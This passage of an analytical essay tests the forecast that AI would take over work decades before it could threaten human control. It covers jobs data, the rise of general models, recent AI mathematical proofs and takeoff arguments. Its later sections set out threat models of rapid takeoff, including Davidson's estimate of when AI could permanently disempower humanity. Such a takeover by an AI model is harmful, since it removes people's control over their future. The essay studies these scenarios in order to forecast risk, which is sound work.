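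Physical work has changed more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most weld, lift or assemble in places that people have arranged around them, as Michie would have expected. The driverless taxi company Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in the year before. Taxis and ride-hailing cars in New York City give about that many rides in three weeks.

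Household robots are further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid, and it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it didn't know, so people would still do some of the housework. There are signs of faster progress in software. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test of robot control, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. But simulations leave out real conditions, such as wet kitchen floors, unless someone programs them in.

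### Jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how far a language model could take over or speed up the tasks in each job.

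Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. The economists therefore found no evidence of economy-wide job losses.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the headline result:

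0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. A little under half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than firing them, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap had been 15 per cent in the data for July 2025.

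The pattern fits AI as a cause quite well. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright instead of getting help with it. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computing jobs, or adjust for remote work. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

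Other economists have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In *AI and the US labour market*, written for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) also judged that the effect on total American employment has been small so far, but that evidence of harm to particular groups is growing. AI probably explains some of the change in young people's hiring, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

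On 8 October 2026 the Banque de France published a comparable study of France. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI could more easily perform or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall in junior hiring in office occupations at 28 per cent.

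Those are large numbers, but Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending. If a firm hires fewer people but also loses fewer, its headcount can stay the same. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. A young person looking for a first job is worse off in such a market even if no job has disappeared, because there are fewer openings.

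The link to AI looks weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found that young people were having more trouble getting work but that AI was not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). A weak economy can reduce hiring whether or not a job is exposed to AI. The Canadian finding does not refute the American result, which compares exposed and unexposed jobs, but it is a reason not to blame AI every time a graduate can't find a job.

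Surveys of employers' expectations are also inconclusive. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in a survey of the wider euro area, reported in a note from the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may help firms expand, or expanding firms may have more money to spend on AI. Heavy users could also be hiring while employment in their industry falls, if they take business from competitors that then lay people off.

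### Output

If machines were already doing a large share of human work, national output would have changed a great deal. Suppose that they took over a fifth of all work and that everyone they replaced found an equally productive job elsewhere. The remaining four fifths of the old work would then occupy the whole workforce, and output would rise by a quarter:

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

If machines replaced a fifth of the workforce and none of those people found other work, output would stay the same and a fifth of the workforce would be idle. In practice, some would find other work and add to output, so the change would appear in either the output figures or the unemployment figures.

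In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three quarters of that went on imports. A foreign chip is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying one leaves GDP unchanged. Including the effects of the stock market boom that accompanied the building, Furman estimated that GDP was about 0.6 per cent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result.

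These gains come from spending on AI, and Furman's calculation excludes the work that AI does. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues largely agreed, and thought the recent pickup in American productivity probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

GDP does miss some things. If an accountant uses a chatbot to finish the day's work by two o'clock and doesn't tell anyone, the time saved doesn't show up in any statistic. GDP also leaves out free advice from an AI on a tax form or a rash, even if it replaces an hour of paid work. But the amount of hidden leisure and free advice would have to be enormous to conceal a quarter of the economy.

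### Slow diffusion or old data

Machines can complete two in five of these freelance projects, yet little has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one possible explanation in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argue that a new technology reaches the economy in steps. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using the products, and finally organisations rearrange themselves to benefit from them. They expect the last steps to take decades, because people, firms and laws change slowly however fast research moves, and because mistakes in fields like medicine are harmful enough to justify caution.

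Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known comparison is with electricity. Factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came about forty years later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and laid out their buildings to suit the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into tests, since a model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to do much of a lawyer's job.

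The French survey supports them. Two thirds of firms had the tools, but most of those could not yet identify any gain from using them, which suggests that lack of access is not the obstacle.

One reply is that the statistics describe older machines. The ADP records end in June 2026, the Federal Reserve economists did most of their analysis that month, and the French firms answered their questionnaire in the spring. Fable 5.2, which has more than twice the automation rate of its predecessor, came out in November, too late for any employment figure published so far to reflect it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' use of it was still modest.

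Employment also tends to respond late. A firm that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who leave, which is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing staff, so hiring falls well before headcount does. The change the American and French economists found was in the hiring of young people.

Both explanations fit the figures so far and differ mainly in what they imply for the next few years. If slow diffusion is the bottleneck, a much better model should change employment only modestly. If the data are merely late, the effects should grow quickly once firms have had a year or two with systems that finish whole projects. The American gap for young workers widened by four percentage points in eleven months. That is slow compared with the rise in test scores, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's diffusion account, but most of those months came before agents were much good at whole projects.

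The comparison with electricity may also be less apt for agents than for chatbots. Owners had to reorganise their factories around the electric motor, but a client can send a brief to an agent instead of a freelancer without changing the brief, the deadline or the finished file. Freelance markets are therefore a good place for an early test. If agents can do 41 per cent of such projects and freelancers' earnings still hold up through 2027, slow reorganisation will be a poor explanation, and it will be more likely that the index measures something clients do not much want. If freelancers' earnings collapse while salaried employment barely changes, that will support the diffusion account of firms.

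### Where this leaves the work date

W had not arrived by December 2026 on any reasonable reading of "a large share". If machines had taken over even a fifth of all work, the effect on output or unemployment would have been many times larger than any that economists have measured. This is consistent with Gates's forecast, since his remarks to Levy put W between about 2035 and 2045.

For work done at a computer, W could come well before 2035. The automation rate has risen from almost nothing to two fifths in little over a year, and it is unlikely to stop there. Manual work looks slower to automate, and it makes up too much of the economy for office work alone to determine when W arrives overall.

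The Remote Labor Index supports the idea that machines *could* do a lot of paid work before they can threaten anyone's control. But the first assumption requires them to be doing that work already by then. They don't yet do a large share of it, even though AI has become very capable in other ways and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In the staged prediction, useful but unintelligent machines fill the workplace first, but so far AI has gained intelligence faster than it has taken over jobs.

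Slow diffusion can shorten the gap between W and the danger date, D, although people often find it reassuring. Every year that firms spend reorganising makes W later. It makes D later too only if a system has to spread through the economy before it can be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor tend to think it does, because on their view a machine gets power from the uses people put it to. If a system could be dangerous inside the laboratory that built it, D would stay where it was, and the decades-long gap that Gates was counting on would start later and be shorter.

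## From narrow programs to general models

Claude Fable 5.2 completed two fifths of the Remote Labor Index as a single model, without separate systems for architecture, animation and data analysis. In 2015 Gates had expected different machines to have different skills.

### Why the machines seemed likely to be narrow

His expectation fitted almost every successful AI system of the time. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts, because its engineers had built it around chess. Driverless cars depended on sensors, maps and software for interpreting the road, and could not do unrelated tasks such as sorting letters.

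Expert systems like XCON were narrow because programmers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their rules into code, so every new subject needed new interviews. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

By 2015 machine learning had replaced many of these hand-written rules. The same kind of training could produce a fraud detector or a photo labeller, but each finished model could still do only one task. To detect fraudulent logins, for example, a company had to collect past logins, mark each one as honest or fraudulent, and train a model on them.

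The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), written by a committee of American government agencies, described "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Each application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to expand narrow systems into general ones had made little progress. The committee agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away.

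Professional societies had told the White House much the same. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, excerpts comments by Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Smith thought the publicity around the recent successes of Watson, IBM's quiz-show champion, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had misled people into believing that AI had general, transferable intelligence.

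Smith was right about Watson and AlphaGo. Sixty years of narrow programs were good evidence about the methods that produced them, but weaker evidence about methods nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

### Three routes to general AI

At workshops in 2016, White House officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three routes and gave an example of what to look for in each.

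| Route | How AI would become general | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Broadening | Developers gradually extend narrow systems until a single one covers many loosely defined tasks | A robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning |
| Unifying methods | Researchers merge techniques that each suit a different kind of problem | One method that handles a range of uses that previously needed several |
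| Solving transfer | Researchers solve particular technical problems, above all how a system can apply what it learned from one task to another | A model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then picks up Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly |

### How general models arose

General models came from training a network on a task that looks trivial, predicting the next word.

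A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it a passage of text, and it gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. They then compare its prediction with the word that actually follows. If the network gave that word a probability p, its error is:

error = −ln(p)

A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. After each batch of text, the training software shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of words.

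The text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use almost any writing they can get. The variety of the writing matters as much as the amount. Predicting the end of a sentence in a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a computer program requires some knowledge of programming. The network uses the same parameters to predict all kinds of text, so it does better if what it learns from one kind also helps with others.

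In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from about eight million web pages. Nobody had trained it specifically to summarise or translate, but it could do a little of both. OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from the training text, but GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly.

Its successor, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger. In 2020 OpenAI showed that users could give GPT-3 a new task by typing a few examples, without changing any of its parameters. For many jobs, writing a paragraph now replaced the months of data collection previously needed to set up a system.

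A network trained only to predict text is awkward to use. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. People write good answers for it to imitate, then compare pairs of its own answers and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first network to produce answers that the second rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI's human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training.

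From about 2024, developers also trained models heavily on tasks with checkable results, such as solving mathematics problems and writing computer programs. A model makes many attempts, a checker grades them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This made models much better at long chains of reasoning.

In the last step, developers reuse the finished model by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a file store and a command line. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text so it can choose the next action. A model running in this loop is called an agent. The same model can work as a tutor, a programmer or a bookkeeper, depending mostly on its instructions and tools.

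### Which route this resembles

General models came closest to the transfer route. A model trained mostly on English can translate Chinese into French and write passable Russian verse, which is very close to the example in the table. The researchers of 2016 saw transfer as a technical problem that someone would have to solve, but much of it came as a by-product of training large networks on varied text.

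In 2016 engineers used different network designs for translation, speech and images. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translation, now works for all three.

The broadening route, which is closest to Gates's picture, least resembles what happened. General models were broad from the start and poor at nearly everything, and later versions improved across the whole range. Nobody built one by adding tasks to a chess program or a driverless car. Housecleaning, the milestone for this route, is still out of reach, so an official who had watched only for a capable cleaning robot would have seen little reason for concern in 2026.

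### Drexler's case for separate services

In January 2019, a month before GPT-2, the engineer Eric Drexler argued at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could surpass people at everything while remaining divided into specialised parts. If he was right, a version of the second assumption could hold even with superhuman machines.

Drexler began by observing that AI systems perform tasks, or in his terms provide services. Research and development is also a set of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. The result is a service that develops new services. When someone needs a job done that no existing system can do, they request a new system, and the development service builds and tests it. Together, the services can do whatever a general AI could do, although no single one has to be general. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides, Drexler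 wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" plays the same role as the "G" in AGI.

Drexler thought this arrangement would appeal to engineers, who already build complicated software from parts they can test separately. A translation service, for example, does not need the systems that developed it. He also thought the arrangement would be safer. Translation has a clear beginning and end, so a translator could know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry and still apply all of it to the sentence it was translating. He concluded that general agents, which act on their own across many fields, would offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services already provided. He thought such agents were possible but expected the services to arrive earlier, and warned that the services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

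The translation example now counts partly against him. Broad knowledge did make translation better, as he expected, but it also meant that the translation service was no longer narrow. A network that knows enough chemistry to translate a chemistry paper can also answer a user's questions about chemistry.

Cost favoured general models as well. Suppose that a separate system costs $1 million for each job, while a general model costs $1 billion once and then $1,000 to adapt to each job. These figures are invented, but with them the general model is cheaper once the number of jobs exceeds:

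$1,000,000,000 ÷ ($1,000,000 − $1,000) ≈ 1,001

An economy contains far more than a thousand kinds of job, and many are too small to justify a million-dollar system of their own. Under Drexler's arrangement, those jobs would not be automated until the development service became very cheap. In 2023 he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown how a single technology could provide many such services.

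His account of how people would organise AI has held up better. Developers usually leave a model's parameters fixed while customers use it, so development and use remain largely separate. Agents also work in teams with divided roles. In August 2026 Anthropic described a result that Claude had found about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Claude had been asked to attack a much harder problem, and in one stage of the work it coordinated about 60 subagents, further copies of a model that each take on part of a job.

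The same general model can fill every position in such a team, even though the team looks like Drexler's collection of services, with one worker reading papers, another running calculations and another checking the results. The staged prediction assumed that narrowness would limit what a machine could do if it malfunctioned or malicious people gained control of it. Deep Blue, for example, had no abilities outside chess. A general model that a company uses as a bookkeeper can still write software, and its instructions and tools restrict how it uses that ability without removing it.

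### Moravec's paradox

General models are much better at some kinds of work than others, and they tend to struggle most with what people find easy. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms, and the results were a shock. According to Moravec, the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

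Little had changed by 1991. His university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They consider it difficult, but they consider walking across a cluttered room easy because everyone can do it. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas like chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

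He was only partly right about what would stay difficult. He expected common sense to be hard for machines, as perception was, and thought they would acquire it through robots that learned to simulate the rooms around them. In his timetable, robots would move first, then learn, then imagine, and would not reason like people until 2030 to 2040. Language models instead learned a good deal of common sense from text, without handling physical objects.

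Some kinds of perception also proved easier than he expected. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the best system's error rate on a well-known test of labelling photographs fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. The paradox now applies mostly to movement and touch in untidy places.

Another explanation for this remaining difficulty is a shortage of data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but nobody has a comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass. If evolution is the main reason, robots may lag for a long time because the problem itself is hard, but if data is the main reason, they could improve quickly once companies have recorded enough movements. Both explanations are probably partly true. The robots now entering homes will test them, since people guide these robots by remote control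 and the companies can record the movements.

### Theorems and housework in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably spaced square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that any excess over 1 in the exponent of n must shrink towards zero as n grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements give at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

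The model found the arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also described it as a language model trained for general reasoning. Deep Blue's victory showed nothing about what AI could do outside chess, whereas this result came from the kind of system companies use for office work.

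More results followed in November. One concerns a pair of formulas that look almost identical. For a square table of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained how strong the results are. A calculation counts as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows in the table. Such a power can be written as:

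n^k = e^(k × ln n)

Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least this many additions and multiplications, for some fixed positive number c:

e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3))

Whatever value k has, (ln n)^(4/3) multiplied by c eventually overtakes k × ln n, so no fixed power of n is enough.

In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson described a new method for connecting all the points in a network with the lowest total weight, a problem his wife had spent about two years on. The three computer scientists who published the method credited its main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model.

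The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day volunteers had checked the proof with several independent programs and certified it as correct.

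Torres (2026) noted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The work therefore resembled Licklider's partnership more than the unit distance result did, although Claude did far more than the calculating and plotting that Licklider had in mind.

Household robots did not keep up. In July 2026 the company 1X showed its humanoid, NEO, with new hands that could build with Lego, unzip a jacket and open a bag of snacks (Ulanoff, 2026, *Neo robot hands breakthrough can build LEGOs, unzip jackets*). The hands can sense touch and control their force. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, pointed out that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October NEO was on sale, but a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды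 наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

The comparison is a little unfair to the robots, because mathematics forgives failure and housework does not. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a computer can recognise a correct proof. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

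1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

Now suppose that a robot has a 1 per cent chance of dropping each dish it handles, and that it handles 40 a day. The chance of at least one accident in a day is:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

The model is almost certain to prove its theorem, even though nearly every attempt fails, because it can keep trying and needs only one success. The robot nearly always succeeds, but it handles so many objects that it still drops one every third day. Much paid work falls between these two cases. An agent can redraft a report ten times before anyone sees it, but it gets only one attempt at sending a payment to the right account.

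### General before widely employed

The second assumption has proved wrong. General models were on sale by 2020 and very widely used by 2023, while machines still do much less than a fifth of the work that people did in 2015. General models therefore arrived well before W, when machines would still have been narrow on Gates's account.

These models are not yet general AI in the strict sense, and even Fable 5.2 failed on most of the freelance projects. Neither of the old categories, narrow and general AI, fits a machine that can attempt almost any task done at a desk, does some better than any person, and fails at others that a competent freelancer would finish.

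Most machines that do physical work are still narrow. A factory robot welds the parts that people put in front of it, and a driverless taxi only drives. General models are also limited in how they learn on the job. A new bookkeeper gets to know a firm's habits, while a model with fixed parameters has to rely on notes, stored files and reminders from its users. Gates argued in 2023 that many office tasks do not require continuous learning, and the freelance results suggest he was right about quite a lot of them.

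His forecast of a long gap is harder to defend, because he expected machines to remain narrow for nearly all of it. Much of the move from narrow to general machines has already happened, before machines have taken over most of the work, so that move can no longer add decades of delay afterwards. Any long gap after W would have to come mostly from the time needed to get from today's broad but uneven models to machines that could threaten human control.

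## How long the step from weak to strong takes

Gates expected most of his "few decades" to pass before anyone built a general AI, and very little time to pass between general AI and superintelligence. Other people had been arguing about both periods since at least 2008, mostly in debates about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Some expected a sudden change and others a gradual one, but even those who expected a gradual change usually allowed much less time than Gates did.

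### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from an unimpressive AI to an overwhelmingly powerful one in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought AI would grow powerful along with the whole economy, with many firms contributing and none getting far ahead.

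Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that a modest improvement in the design of a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do. A person's brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, and evolution took only a few million years to produce the difference. Yet people have visited the Moon, while chimpanzees have not invented even the spear-thrower. A project might also lack one idea, make little progress for years, and then succeed suddenly when somebody had it. After that, the AI could copy itself onto more computers and improve its own program, which would start an intelligence explosion. Competitors would struggle to catch up because improvements to one AI's design might be useless in another's.

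Hanson thought that capable minds depend mostly on knowing a great many things, and that clever general ideas about how to design a mind had mattered much less. He thought no single project could collect all that knowledge quickly. He also expected AI developers to behave like other firms, which buy parts from one another, hire one another's staff and copy what works. Britain gained a great deal by industrialising first, but other countries followed within decades, and Britain never ran the world's economy alone.

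By Hanson's rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. If AI caused another change of similar size, the doubling time would fall to somewhere between these two figures:

15 years ÷ 67 ≈ 2.7 months

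15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

The takeoff Hanson describes is gradual in the sense that everyone takes part in it, but an economy that doubles every few weeks or months would leave little time to prepare. He and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about who would lead the change than about whether it would take decades.

Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right so far. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest, and the leading companies have stayed close together. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. But one fairly simple training method, applied at scale, made the models capable in almost every subject, which fits Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than Hanson's. These results don't show whether one project could pull ahead later, once AI does most of the research.

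### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the gradual side a definition that people could check against economic statistics. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. If output grows at a rate r each year, the time it takes to double is:

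T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r)

| Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% (roughly the rate today) | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The shortest path that meets the definition takes only five years, with one doubling in four years and the next in one. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting with eight years, the whole sequence would take:

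8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 years

Output would be sixteen times larger at the end, a rise that takes more than ninety years at today's rate. Christiano thought that the time between very powerful AI, which might cause growth of 50 per cent a year, and incredibly powerful AI, which might cause 100 per cent, would probably be years rather than months or decades. So even his "slow" takeoff is far quicker than the few decades Gates expected. People often confuse different meanings of "slow". AI Impacts notes that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. By those definitions, Gates's gap is slow, but most of what Christiano called slow is moderate.

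Christiano argued that somebody would build a slightly worse AI before the most powerful one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. The worse AI would have nearly as large an effect on the world, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He thought most inventions fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

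He considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against him. If the slightly worse AI were like a chimpanzee next to a human, it would be of little use, and the better one would come as a shock. He answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. This reply has held up well, since companies have found paying customers for each generation of language models, including quite poor ones.

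The second step looks weaker. Useful systems did come first, as Christiano predicted, but their effect on economic output is still very small, even though a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is presumably not far below the most powerful AI he had in mind.

### Davidson's calculation

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of research on AI risk, tried to estimate how long takeoff would last. He measured it from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. By "readily" he meant that firms would profit from automating a task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. By the end of takeoff, he believed, AI could very probably disempower humanity permanently.

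This interval is close to the gap, G, but it starts when machines could do a fifth of the work, whether or not they are doing it.

Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more computing it takes to train the AI at the end of the interval than the AI at the start. He measured it in effective compute, which also counts improvements in the training methods:

effective compute = quality of software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

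Doubling the efficiency of the software therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

He had only weak evidence for the distance. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough:

300 × 300 = 90,000

Davidson got a shorter distance from data on human brain size and test scores, which imply that a brain 10 per cent larger adds about 5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such increases (1.1²⁴ ≈ 10), which would add 120 points. He called this extrapolation heroic, but he thought 120 points would probably cover the distance. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times as much computing to train, so this method gives a distance of about 100. His overall best guess was 10,000, and he considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

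For the speed, he first assumed that only people did the research. Effective compute would then grow by about half a factor of ten each year, and 10,000 is four factors of ten:

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

He then made the calculation more realistic in stages.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
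| More bottlenecks, with people still doing all the research | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The last drop has two causes. If general AI needs only a little more computing than companies already use, the distance cannot be very large, so the runs contain fewer large distances than his best guess implied. Some runs also assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI is already helping a lot with research when the interval begins.

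A tenth of the runs finished within 0.8 years, a tenth took more than 12.5 years, and one in a hundred took more than 28. Davidson's own forecast also had a median of three years, but he allowed for delays that his calculation left out and put the chance of more than twenty years at 10 per cent. He therefore considered a gap of several decades possible but unlikely.

#### Which inputs matter most

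Takeoff time depends most on the total computing needed to train a general AI, followed by the distance from weak to strong. The next most important factors are how much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles and how much a given amount of research improves software. When Davidson cut his median estimate of the total computing needed by a factor of 100,000, median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. A lower total shortens the distance and lets a company cover much of it by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

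From this Davidson drew an argument that bears directly on Gates. It is hard, he thought, to believe all of the following at once:

- AI systems weaker than general AI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year
- general AI does not need an extreme amount of computing
- decades will pass between those valuable systems and general AI

If weak systems earn a lot of money, investors will spend far more on training better ones, and the weak systems will help with the research. The largest training runs will then grow very quickly, and someone will train general AI within about ten years unless it needs an extreme amount of computing. Gates predicted that early machines would be very useful and that dangerous ones would come only decades later. Both can be true only if general AI is extremely hard to build.

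Davidson assumed that present methods would be enough to reach general AI, given sufficient computing and steady improvements, and he left out any shortage of training data. If general AI requires a new idea that more spending would not produce, the gap could be much longer than his median estimate, though there would be no particular reason to expect "a few decades".

Slow adoption would not support Gates's prediction either. Davidson put the value of automating a fifth of cognitive work at about $10 trillion a year, a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labour. Because firms take time to adopt available AI, he expected the gap between AI actually adding that much to output and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than his calculated figure. He thought the danger could even come first.

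A model that completes two fifths of a varied set of freelance projects may be near Davidson's starting point, although a lot of mental work is very different from those projects. If the interval began at the end of 2026, it would end in late 2029 by his median estimate, and after the middle of 2039 in the slowest tenth of his runs.

### From human level to superintelligence

Davidson thought AI would probably take less than a year to go from matching professionals at all cognitive tasks to greatly surpassing them. Software was already becoming about twice as efficient each year, and he expected general AI to increase the research effort more than tenfold. Gates also expected almost no delay, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy had said that a machine equal to people would soon be superior.

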